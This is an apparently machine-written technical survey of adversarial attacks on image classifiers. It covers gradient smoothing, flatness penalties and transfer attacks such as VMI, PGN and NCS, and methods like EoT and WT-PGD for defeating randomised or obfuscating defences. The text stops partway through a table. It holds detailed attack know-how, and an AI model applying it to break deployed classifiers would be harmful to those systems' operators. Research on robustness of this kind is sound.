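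Every isolated peak of the loss in a ReLU network lies on a kink or at the edge of the attacker's budget. Inside a linear region the loss is a convex function of the input, so it can't have an isolated maximum in the region's interior. The trace at a point therefore can't distinguish the flat maxima that a smoothed attack favours from the sharp peaks it avoids. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) includes the Hessian's lack of negative eigenvalues in its theory of attacks that transfer between models. The result is correct but describes the loss only between kinks.

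Something similar happens with second derivatives in the weights. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, distinguishes the Hessian of the loss averaged over data from the Hessian that automatic differentiation computes with the pattern of active neurons held fixed. The difference is the curvature at activation boundaries, which Itin calculates for simple ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. It can have either sign. This is only an analogy, because Itin averages over data rather than input noise, but in both cases differentiating the averaged function captures curvature that averaging pointwise Hessians leaves out.

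### Measuring the curvature with gradients

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) measures how pairs of input features jointly affect a ReLU network's output. The Hessian of a logit is useless for this because it is zero almost everywhere, and averaging it over noisy copies of the input still gives zero. The method instead estimates the Hessian of the Gaussian-smoothed output from gradients at n noisy inputs, using the formula for H_σ derived from Stein's identity in the previous section. An estimate from a finite sample may not be symmetric, so the method averages it with its transpose.

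Torop and colleagues prove that the formula holds for any function with bounded slope, even if it has kinks. For a single ReLU at its kink, the gradient is 1 when ξ is positive and 0 when ξ is negative. The average of ξ times the gradient is σφ(0), and dividing by σ² gives 0.40/σ, as in the table above. The method estimates curvature from the correlation between the noise and the gradient, so it doesn't need the network's second derivative.

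They also bound the number of samples. For the error in the matrix (its largest effect on any unit vector) to stay below η with probability at least 1 − γ, it is enough that

n ≥ (4/η²) (C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²,

where they take the larger of two such expressions with different constants C and c. The constants depend on the network and the noise. They can also grow with d, because the noise vectors get longer, so the bound doesn't tell a user how many samples a particular image needs. Small σ makes the problem harder, since the typical size of a single sample is proportional to 1/σ.

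Storing the full matrix takes memory proportional to d², which Torop and colleagues put at about 10¹⁰ for ImageNet. Computing only the trace doesn't require the matrix, because the previous section's formula for tr H_σ averages one number per noisy copy. Torop and colleagues also found that adding −ξ to the sample for every ξ can speed up convergence.

### Fit and attack strength

In one experiment, Torop and colleagues trained a two-input network to output x₁x₂ multiplied by 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the origin, the smoothed mixed derivative was about 2.5, the mean of the four values, for all but the smallest σ. They also tried the common alternative of replacing every ReLU with Softplus, a smooth approximation with adjustable sharpness, but the mixed derivative was then close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of settings. Softplus rounds each kink over a fixed range of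 the neuron's weighted sum, so in a first-layer neuron with larger weights, the rounding covers a shorter distance in the input.

They then tested how well a quadratic built from the smoothed gradient and Hessian matched the real network within a ball around each image. The quadratic had the lowest mean squared error in all 18 comparisons, which covered three image datasets, two kinds of output and three radii. For CIFAR-10 logits at a radius of 0.25, the error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with the smoothed gradient and 0.00098 with the smoothed Hessian added. The Hessian captured real structure, although the smoothed gradient removed most of the error.

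The attack results are more relevant here. The attacker tried to lower the probability of a ResNet-18's originally predicted class on CIFAR-10 images, under an ℓ2 budget. The table shows the percentage of 200 test images that kept their original prediction, so a lower percentage means a more successful attack.

| Information used | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
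| Plain gradient and Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

Smoothing the gradient made the attack much stronger at every budget above the smallest. Adding the smoothed Hessian gained at most 3.5 percentage points, or seven images, and weakened the attack at the largest budget. The unsmoothed Hessian was almost useless. These attacks compute one approximation and take one step, and the comparison doesn't include PGD, so the results don't show how much smoothing would add to a strong attack. They suggest that an attacker can benefit greatly from smoothing without using the Hessian explicitly.

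Some later methods still smooth the activations instead. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) uses Softplus and mentions *SmoothHess* as a possible replacement, while *H-Sets* (2026) uses another smooth approximation to ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) starts from the same gradient identity and applies Stein's identity again, so its estimate needs only function values. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) also estimates a smoothed Hessian, but its analysis assumes four continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have.

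### A trace needs a noise level

The Hessian trace of the smoothed loss, tr H_σ, is therefore the quantity worth reporting for a ReLU network, along with the σ used to compute it. It includes both the curvature that cross-entropy adds and the curvature at the kinks, and it can be negative. Averaging the Hessians that automatic differentiation returns at many noisy copies isn't a substitute, since for the sharp peak above it gives about +0.25 instead of −3.7.

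The choice of σ can change even the sign of the estimate. Torop and colleagues trained another two-input network on data in which the mixed derivative was 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. Their estimate at the origin was about 1 for small σ and moved towards −5 as σ approached 1. Both values correctly describe the network at different scales. The choice of σ also limits the size of the smoothed curvature. For a loss between 0 and C, *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) proves a limit of about C/σ² in any direction, so reducing σ by a factor of ten raises the limit a hundredfold.

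The formula (σ²/2) tr H is still inaccurate when the smoothed trace, tr H_σ, replaces tr H. At a ReLU kink, tr H_σ is 0.40/σ, so the formula gives 0.20σ, only half the actual change from smoothing. It underestimates the change because the smoothed trace is larger at lower noise levels.

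## Attacks built on one model to fool another

An attacker who can't see inside a target classifier can still try to fool it with a transfer attack. They compute an adversarial image using the gradients of a surrogate model they own, without querying the target, and then submit the image to the target in the hope that it works there too.

Running PGD on a surrogate produces images that transfer poorly to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, took ten signed gradient steps on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The images fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. Much of the high loss the attack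 found was therefore specific to the surrogate.

### Averaging the surrogate's gradient

Wu and colleagues attributed poor transfer between models to the fine detail of the surrogate's gradient. Two accurate classifiers must roughly agree on where the classes lie, so their losses should have a similar large-scale shape, but the small fluctuations can differ. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input should remove these fluctuations and leave the part that the two models share.

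Their variance-reduced attack, which the first section described, runs PGD with the gradient averaged over m noisy copies of the input, usually 20.

They tested the idea directly by measuring the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two pairs of models, one with similar architectures and one with different architectures. In both pairs, the averaged gradient was closer to the target's gradient than the plain gradient was, and the similarity kept rising with m.

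A toy calculation shows why averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of the input should align it better with the target's gradient. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, all perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity is then 1/10. If the surrogate's private part is independent at each noisy copy, averaging 20 copies shrinks it from 3 to 0.67, and the similarity rises to 0.26. More copies can't raise it above 0.32, because the target's gradient still has its own private part. This also suggests why the noise scale σ must not be too small. Copies that are very close together have nearly the same private part, so averaging doesn't remove it.

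Wu and colleagues also examined a single image, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. They split the surrogate's plain gradient into a component along the averaged gradient and a remainder. A small step along either component fooled the surrogate. A small step along the averaged gradient also fooled the target, but even a large step along the remainder did not change the target's predicted label.

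The attack results are strong, and the comparison is fairer than many later ones because both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 small steps, while the smoothed attack took five larger steps and averaged 20 gradients at each. The perturbation budget was 15, and the table gives the percentage of images that fooled the target.

| Surrogate → target | Plain | Smoothed |
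|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34 → DenseNet-121 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-152 | 14.3 | 33.5 |
| VGG-13 → DenseNet-121 | 24.1 | 49.2 |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

One might suspect that the smoothed attack gained simply by taking fewer steps and so fitting the surrogate less closely. Another of their experiments makes this unlikely. With five steps of the same size and no averaging, the transfer rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 was 15.9%, lower than with 100 steps. (They drew a fresh set of images for each experiment, so the comparison is approximate.)

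Smoothing also improves attacks that use momentum, a common technique in which each step follows a running sum of the gradients from earlier steps. Attacks built on ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 65.6% of the time with momentum alone, 73.1% with smoothing alone and 86.5% with both. It makes sense that the two don't fully duplicate each other, since momentum averages gradients along the attack's path and smoothing averages them around each point on it.

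Smoothing barely helped when the surrogate was LeNet, a small early network that classified only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The multi-step attack's transfer rate rose from 30.8% to 31.7% against a ResNet-20 and from 30.6% to 31.3% against a DenseNet, although smoothing helped a lot when either of those networks was the surrogate and the other was the target. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's poor accuracy gives it very different decision boundaries. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to a shared part that is too small for averaging to reveal much.

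Transfer rates were highest with a noise level σ of about 15 for ResNet-18 and about 20 for DenseNet-161, and fell when σ was smaller or larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small σ leaving the fluctuations in place and a large one biasing the gradient.

### What the trace rewards

The explanation so far concerns noisy gradients. Another explanation, based on the Hessian trace, is that smoothing helps by leading the attacker to flatter maxima.

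Smoothing takes more height off a sharp peak than off a flat one, because the sharp peak's trace is more negative. (In a ReLU network, this applies only to the trace of the smoothed loss.) Take two Gaussian-shaped peaks with a single input, far enough apart to treat separately. One has height 1 and width 0.1, the other height 0.8 and width 1. Smoothing with σ = 0.3 multiplies a peak's height by 1/√(1 + σ²/w²), where w is its width:

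| | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Original height | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second derivative at the top | −100 | −0.8 |
| Height after smoothing | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Height according to the trace formula | −3.50 | 0.76 |

The plain attacker prefers the sharp peak, but smoothing switches the preference to the broad peak once σ exceeds about 0.076. At σ = 0.3, the trace formula predicts the right preference, but the value it gives for the sharp peak is meaningless because the noise is three times as wide as the peak.

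Probably the cleanest argument for expecting flat maxima to transfer treats the target's loss as a copy of the surrogate's, shifted sideways. If the shift is 0.2, an attacker who chose the top of the sharp peak gets a loss of 0.14 on the target, and one who chose the broad peak gets 0.78. If the shift is random and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average loss on the target is exactly the surrogate's smoothed loss L_σ, so maximising L_σ is the best the attacker can do. Real models, however, don't differ by a simple shift.

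Seeking flatness can also lower the loss too much. If the broad peak had a height of only 0.35, smoothing would still leave it slightly above the sharp one, and the attacker would give up a loss of 1 for a loss of 0.35. That is a bad choice if the two models are nearly the same. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that in all flatness attacks, the attacker has to keep the maximum high as well as flat.

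The Hessian trace is a poor measure of flatness. Away from a peak, maximising the smoothed loss favours upward curvature, so at equal loss it favours the bottom of a bowl over a level plateau. Opposite curvatures cancel in the trace, as in the first section's two-coordinate example, so the loss can fall steeply on two sides of a point where the trace is zero. The effect of slope also cancels when the loss is averaged over symmetric noise, which matters because an attack often ends at the edge of its budget, where the loss may still be rising.

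### Penalising more than the average

Later attacks modify the smoothed objective in ways that deal with some of these gaps. The closest relative is variance tuning, from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*. They define

V(x) = (mean gradient over random neighbours of x) − ∇L(x)

and call it the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients. For small uniform noise of half-width a, V is approximately (a²/6)∇(tr H), the correction to the gradient that the second section derived. Their attack, VMI-FGSM or VMI for short, adds V from the previous step to the current gradient and uses momentum. If it used V from the current step, the sum would simply be the averaged gradient. VMI is therefore a slightly delayed form of smoothing, with cube-shaped noise of half-width 1.5ε, and it doesn't penalise slope or cancelling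 curvatures either.

VMI raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target. The baseline was the same momentum attack without V. However, VMI computed 21 gradients at each of its ten steps and the baseline computed one, so the gain isn't directly comparable with those in Wu and colleagues' table.

Reverse adversarial perturbation, RAP, replaces the average neighbour with the worst one:

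maximise over x_adv the minimum of L(x_adv + n) over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε_n.

An adversarial example scores well only if every point around it has high loss. Finding the lowest loss among these points takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to search for it by gradient descent. A typical setting has 400 outer steps, most of which include ten inner steps for this search.

PGN, short for penalising gradient norm, goes after slope. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, start from the loss minus λ times the largest gradient norm nearby. Finding the largest is impractical, so they draw a random neighbour x′ and use

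L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖.

With g = ∇L(x′), the gradient of this expression is g − λHg/‖g‖. Computing the Hessian product exactly is slow, but a finite difference approximates it. Let v = −g/‖g‖, the downhill direction. Then Hv ≈ (∇L(x′ + αv) − g)/α, and the gradient becomes

(1 − δ) ∇L(x′) + δ ∇L(x′ + αv), with δ = λ/α.

Ge and colleagues got the best transfer with δ = 0.5, which averages the gradient at a random neighbour with the gradient a short step downhill from it. PGN then averages the result over 20 neighbours, so its penalty on slope becomes another way of averaging nearby gradients. The neighbourhood is large, with a half-width of 3ε. This radius worked best against normally trained targets, while a still larger one helped against adversarially trained targets.

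Neighbourhood conditional sampling, NCS, penalises the spread of the loss. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, maximise

(mean loss over neighbours) − λ · (standard deviation of the loss over neighbours).

In a small neighbourhood the loss is nearly linear, so its standard deviation is proportional to the gradient norm. Qiu and colleagues use this to show that PGN is a special case of NCS. NCS also moves each neighbour by up to 0.15ε towards a lower value of the objective, an idea taken from RAP. It estimates the direction from the gradients at the two previous steps, which requires no extra computation. With a single neighbour that can move across the whole neighbourhood, NCS becomes RAP. A later version of the method is called maximin expected flatness (MEF).

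The four measures depend on the local shape of the loss in different ways. The table shows how each changes the attacker's score at a point where the loss is the same in every row.

| Local shape | Mean (Wu and colleagues, VMI) | Worst neighbour (RAP) | Nearby gradient norm (PGN's penalty) | Spread (NCS's penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Bottom of a bowl | higher | no change | lower | lower |
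| Saddle with equal and opposite curvatures | no change | lower | lower | lower |
| Steady slope | no change | lower | lower | lower |

PGN and NCS combine their penalties with a mean over neighbours, and the settings determine which part matters more. For NCS, Qiu and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 with pixels on a 0–1 scale. The gradient of the standard deviation can't be longer than the root-mean-square length of the neighbours' gradients, so the penalty adds at most 0.06% of that length to each step. At these settings, the NCS objective is almost entirely the mean loss over neighbours that the attack has moved slightly towards lower loss.

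### Noise, flatness or interacting pixels

The first evidence for the gradient-noise explanation is Wu and colleagues' similarity test. They took the gradients at the clean image, so the improvement can't have come from ending up at a flatter maximum. Smoothing also helped FGSM, which takes only one step and so doesn't search for a maximum. On CIFAR-10, averaging 100 gradients raised its success rate from 71.6% to 90.0% with a ResNet-20 as the surrogate and a DenseNet as the target.

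The best evidence that flatness helps attacks transfer is an experiment in which Ge and colleagues added their gradient penalty to a plain iterative attack on Inception-v3. Success against Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2% with an exact Hessian calculation, and to 37.9% with the finite-difference approximation. The finite-difference version took less than twice as long as the plain attack, so it can't have been averaging over 20 neighbours. Part of the gain may still come from drawing a new random neighbour at each step, which is smoothing with one sample. The gain is also much smaller than that of the complete method, PGN, which reached 90.6% against Inception-v4 in their main comparison, compared with 51.0% for the momentum attack.

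Ge and colleagues concede that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer. The usual argument is an analogy with training, where flat minima in the weights often go with better performance on new data. More recent papers do offer theorems, but their guarantees depend on how much the surrogate and target differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, derive a lower limit on the target's average loss around an adversarial example. It equals the surrogate's loss, minus a measure of how far from flat the surface is, minus the largest discrepancy between the two models nearby. The attacker can improve the first two terms but has no control over the last. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise finds that flatness helps when the attacker limits the gap between surrogate and target by using a diverse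 set of surrogates. LeNet is also consistent with these results, since flatness on the surrogate guarantees very little when the gap is wide.

A different explanation concerns interactions between perturbed pixels. An attack may raise the surrogate's loss through particular combinations of pixel changes, and another model may not respond to the same combinations. To second order, changing pixels i and j together adds

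H_ij δ_i δ_j

to the sum of their separate effects. These are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, and the trace contains only the diagonal ones. If weaker interactions are what makes an attack transfer, then the trace term can't be the reason, although smoothing might still reduce interactions by blurring the whole surface. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an attack that penalises interactions directly. Its designers found that perturbations with negative interactions transferred better. This is an association, and it doesn't tell us how much of the gain from smoothing, if any, works through interactions.

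The same benchmark helps more with the other two explanations, because it ran dozens of attacks with the same surrogate, budget and images. Its published averages include the ResNet-50 surrogate itself, but the averages below cover only the other 12 models, five of which have some form of defence.

| Attack | What it adds | Average success (%) | Vision transformer (%) | Adversarially trained model (%) |
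|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | plain iterative attack | 21.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 33.1 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| GNP | gradient-norm penalty | 38.9 | 16.9 | 41.2 |
| VMI | mean of nearby gradients | 48.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| RAP | worst neighbour | 49.8 | 23.8 | 42.9 |
| GRA | mean of nearby gradients, with damping where signs fluctuate | 65.4 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| PGN | gradient-norm penalty and mean of nearby gradients | 68.2 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
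| MEF | mean of nearby gradients at low points | 75.7 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | image transformations and random perturbations | 90.4 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

GNP and PGN both penalise the gradient norm using finite differences, but the benchmark's description of GNP includes no random neighbours. GNP beats the momentum attack by 6 points, and PGN beats it by 35. GRA, which averages nearby gradients without an explicit flatness penalty, comes within 3 points of PGN. These results suggest that most of PGN's advantage comes from averaging over neighbours and little from the penalty, but they aren't a controlled experiment. PGN computes 40 gradients per step, and its neighbourhood is twice as wide as the one Wang and He chose for VMI, which may account for much of the gap between PGN and VMI.

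MEF's rank among the gradient methods depends on who runs the comparison. Wang and colleagues credit flatness for its first place, but Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier NCS version and found that PGN usually beat it, for example by 90.5% to 82.5% when attacks built on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4. Wang and colleagues themselves complain about unfair comparisons in this literature. When they ran attacks side by side, several that came after VMI did worse than VMI.

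OPS, which performed best by a clear margin, averages over transformed images as well as random perturbations. Large transformations such as rotating or warping an image are far from the small-noise limit, so OPS's success has no obvious connection to the Hessian trace. It fits better with the idea that an attack transfers when it works on many different versions of the problem.

#### Deceptive flatness

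Zhang and colleagues argue that existing attacks optimise for the wrong kind of flatness. RAP limits how far the loss can fall nearby, but may end at a poor point if its search radius is too small. PGN limits the slope, but may end in a small flat patch with steep drops around it, a problem they call deceptive flatness. They propose penalising both the largest fall in the loss and the largest gradient norm multiplied by the radius.

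In theory, an attacker doesn't need to limit both the drop in loss and the gradient norm. Within an ℓ2 ball, the loss can't fall by more than the radius times the largest gradient norm, so keeping that norm small also limits the drop. Deceptive flatness can arise only because PGN samples a few gradients and never finds the true maximum, so it can miss a steep drop. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram and plots of the loss around a few images, but they don't show how often it happens.

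Their own attack is, if anything, evidence for averaging nearby gradients. The first version followed the gradient at a neighbour plus the two flatness terms. It transferred much less well than the final version, which also adds the plain gradients at three more nearby points. The final attack reached 95.2% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 90.5% for PGN. However, its flatness terms have a coefficient of about 0.003, while each of the four plain gradients has a coefficient of 1, so the update is almost entirely a sum of nearby gradients. They explain the improvement differently, saying that without the extra gradients, the average gradient of their objective changed sign late in the attack, but it's hard to see how flatness terms with such a small coefficient could have caused that.

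#### When averaging hurts

If averaging helps by removing noise, it should stop helping when the surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested this with input diversity, a standard technique that randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size at each step. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and attacked four other ImageNet models:

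| Surrogate | Without resizing (%) | With resizing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

Resizing added 14.6 points for one surrogate but subtracted 10.3 for the other. A little adversarial training is enough to reverse the effect. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training budget, resizing added 13.0 points against a Swin transformer at a budget of zero, but subtracted 5.5 at a budget of 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. Against a different transformer, the loss became clear only at a budget of 2.

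Jiang and Chen then measured how averaging affected the gradients. For each surrogate, they compared the variance of an average over 20 resized copies with the variance of a single gradient under very slight noise. The ratio was 0.057 for the ordinary ResNet-50, so averaging removed most of the noise. It was 1.38 for the adversarially trained one, so random resizing added more variation than averaging removed. Resizing displaced the gradient by about 0.9 times its length in both models, so it introduced similar bias in each but reduced the variance only for the ordinary one. The pattern held for all six ordinary models and for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones.

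The ninth had a gradient as noisy as an ordinary model's. Averaging reduced the variance to 0.027 of its original value, but resizing still caused a 6.6-point drop, so reducing the noise isn't always enough. The flatness explanation also remains possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowers the curvature of the loss, and an attacker has little to gain from looking for flatter spots on a surface that is already flat.

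Gaussian smoothing may not backfire in the same way. Resizing blurs the image, so its average change isn't zero and it doesn't cancel the linear term as symmetric noise does. Jiang and Chen tested PGN, which samples neighbours by adding noise, against a Swin transformer. With the adversarially trained surrogate, it did worse than the simple momentum attack, 33.9% against 42.2%. But it also did slightly worse with the ordinary ResNet-50, 21.8% against 23.9%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PGN is far ahead of the momentum attack from a ResNet-50 to a Swin transformer, 73.6% against 28.1%. This disagreement is too large to conclude much from either result about adding noise to adversarially trained surrogates.

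## Attacks on defences with noisy or rugged loss surfaces

A transfer attacker averages gradients because the surrogate's gradient only partly matches the target's. Even with full access to the target, an attacker may lack a useful gradient, because some defences make it random, misleading or nearly zero. PGD then stalls and the classifier looks robust, although adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget.

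### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms of it. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or because of numerical errors. Stochastic gradients occur when the defence makes new random choices on every run, so one gradient describes only one set of choices. Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run.

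Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were presented at a 2018 machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0% and of two more to below 10%, while the seventh kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the other two defences, kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues believed that it didn't obfuscate gradients.

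To attack a defence with shattered gradients, the attacker runs it as usual but replaces the component that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the component returns an image close to its input, as a denoiser does, the approximation can be the identity function. For vanishing gradients, a change of variables can avoid differentiating through the long computation that causes them.

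The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation, EoT. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make images that stay adversarial when the camera angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker samples random transformations at every step and follows the average gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that the method works for any randomised classifier. If r stands for the defence's random choices, the attacker uses

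∇E_r[L(x; r)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_j ∇L(x; r_j),

with n independent draws r_j.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscation:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without gradients beats one with gradients;
- an unlimited budget doesn't bring 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't increase success.

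They warned that the list might not catch every case, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Random draws and neighbouring inputs

EoT averages over the defence's random choices at a fixed input x, whereas Gaussian smoothing averages over neighbouring inputs x + ξ. If a defence has no randomness, EoT computes the same gradient n times, but smoothing may still help.

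The Hessian trace does not enter the EoT objective when the randomness is inside the network, for example as noise on the weights, because the average E_r[L(x; r)] is then taken at a fixed input. If the defence instead adds Gaussian noise to the input, the EoT objective is the smoothed loss L_σ, with the defender's σ. If the attacker also applies Gaussian smoothing, the total variance is the sum of the two variances.

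Against a randomised defence, an attacker can combine them by taking m neighbours and n random draws at each. Let S be the variance of the gradient between neighbours, after averaging out the defence's randomness, and R the variance due to that randomness at a typical neighbour. The variance of the combined average is

S/m + R/(mn).

Let S be the variance of the gradient between neighbours, and R its variance between draws at the same neighbour. Averaging 256 gradients from 16 neighbours, with 16 draws at each, gives an estimate with variance S/16 + R/256. Using 256 neighbours with one draw at each gives (S + R)/256, which is never larger. So an attacker who wants to average over both neighbours and draws should use a new neighbour for every draw.

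It is hard to tell from a plot whether a randomised defence has a rugged loss surface. If the defence draws new noise at every plotted point, the plot looks jagged even when the average loss is smooth.

### The Weierstrass-transform attack

Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that some defences have a rugged loss surface that EoT can't deal with. Their attack, WT-PGD, is PGD with the gradient averaged over m noisy copies of the current point, as in the first section. If the defence is random, the attack also computes the gradient n times at each copy and averages all mn results.

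The attack used m = n = 16, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), steps of 0.01, and σ = 0.05. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the noise on each pixel is typically larger than the largest change the attacker may make to it. A smaller σ gave too little smoothing, and a larger one put the copies too far away to be informative. The attack hardly improved beyond 16 samples of each kind.

Their bound on the sampling error, which the second section mentioned, assumes that the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

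Kσ√(4d ln(1/γ)/m) + 2K ln(1/γ)/(3m).

At their settings, with 3,072 pixel values and γ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.5K. That is nearly useless, because a typical noisy copy is 2.8 away from x, so the loss there can differ from L(x) by at most 2.8K. The Poincaré inequality from the second section gives a typical error of 0.0125K. Both results concern the value of the loss, but the attack uses its gradient. Neither result applies to losses with jumps.

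Two of the six defences in their experiments do have jumps, and neither uses randomness. The first, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The second, Anti-Adversaries (AA), adds a layer in front of an already trained classifier.

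The other four add Gaussian noise inside the network and train with a term that keeps the noise from shrinking to zero. Parametric noise injection (PNI) learns the noise strength for each layer. Learn2Perturb (L2P) learns a separate strength for each parameter, SE-SNN adds noise only in the next-to-last layer, and weight-covariance alignment (WCA) uses correlated noise.

The table shows each defence's accuracy on a ResNet-18 under plain PGD and then under WT-PGD, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

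| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4 → 34.8 | 31.4 → 13.7 | 22.2 → 17.9 | 10.1 → 9.4 |
| L2P | 56.1 → 47.2 | 20.5 → 18.2 | 26.1 → 11.5 | 18.4 → 10.3 |
| SE-SNN | 39.8 → 21.3 | 13.9 → 12.5 | 18.6 → 8.0 | 15.9 → 5.9 |
| WCA | 61.7 → 53.3 | 58.6 → 37.6 | 41.7 → 27.4 | 39.0 → 10.8 |
| AA | 63.2 → 43.9 | 43.6 → 25.9 | 47.9 → 29.6 | 43.6 → 21.2 |
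| k-WTA | 58.0 → 33.1 | 48.2 → 30.7 | 44.3 → 24.1 | 37.5 → 15.3 |

Smoothing lowered the accuracy in every cell, by 0.7 to 28.2 points. The result for k-WTA is a little surprising because, as the second section showed, averaging sampled gradients misses the jumps in a loss. For example, a staircase that jumps up by 2 at every whole number and slopes down at a rate of 1 in between rises overall, and so does its smoothed version. But its gradient is −1 everywhere between jumps, so an attacker who averages a million gradients still moves in the wrong direction. Since the attack succeeded on k-WTA, the slopes between the jumps in its loss must point towards higher loss at least some of the time.

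Smoothing had also been used against k-WTA before. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an attack that combined 400 PGD steps with a form of gradient averaging. Tramèr and colleagues list k-WTA among the defences for which an attacker should try other ways of optimising the loss, such as attacks that use only the model's scores.

### Counting the gradients

The two numbers in each cell of the table come from attacks that use different amounts of computation. Against k-WTA and AA, WT-PGD computes 16 gradients per step and plain PGD computes one. Against the four randomised defences, WT-PGD computes 256 per step. Plain PGD probably computes 16 there, since its ten-step results are mostly close to those Eustratiadis and colleagues report elsewhere for PGD with EoT.

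Taking more steps, even without smoothing, can account for much of the drop in accuracy. Against L2P on CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 100 plain steps cut accuracy from 56.1% to 20.5%, and smoothing lowered it by only another 2.3 points. Ten smoothed steps, at 2,560 gradients per image, left it at 47.2%. Against WCA on CIFAR-100, however, ten times as many plain steps lowered accuracy by just 2.7 points, while 100 smoothed steps brought it down from 39.0% to 10.8%.

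The fairest comparison is between ten smoothed steps (160 gradients) and 100 plain steps (100 gradients) on the two defences without randomness. Eustratiadis and colleagues ran it for both defences on four combinations of dataset and network, including a larger network and full-resolution photographs. The smoothed attack did better in seven of the eight cases, by 3 to 18 points. In the eighth, AA on CIFAR-10, the two attacks were level at 43.9% and 43.6%. This is good evidence that smoothing uses gradients more efficiently on these two loss surfaces. Against the randomised defences, the smoothed attack did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, but it had a larger gradient budget in all of them.

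Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that EoT and smoothing serve different purposes and work best together. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after ten steps, with the number of gradients per step in brackets.

| Averaging | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 50.6 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| EoT only (16) | 49.1 | 54.4 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
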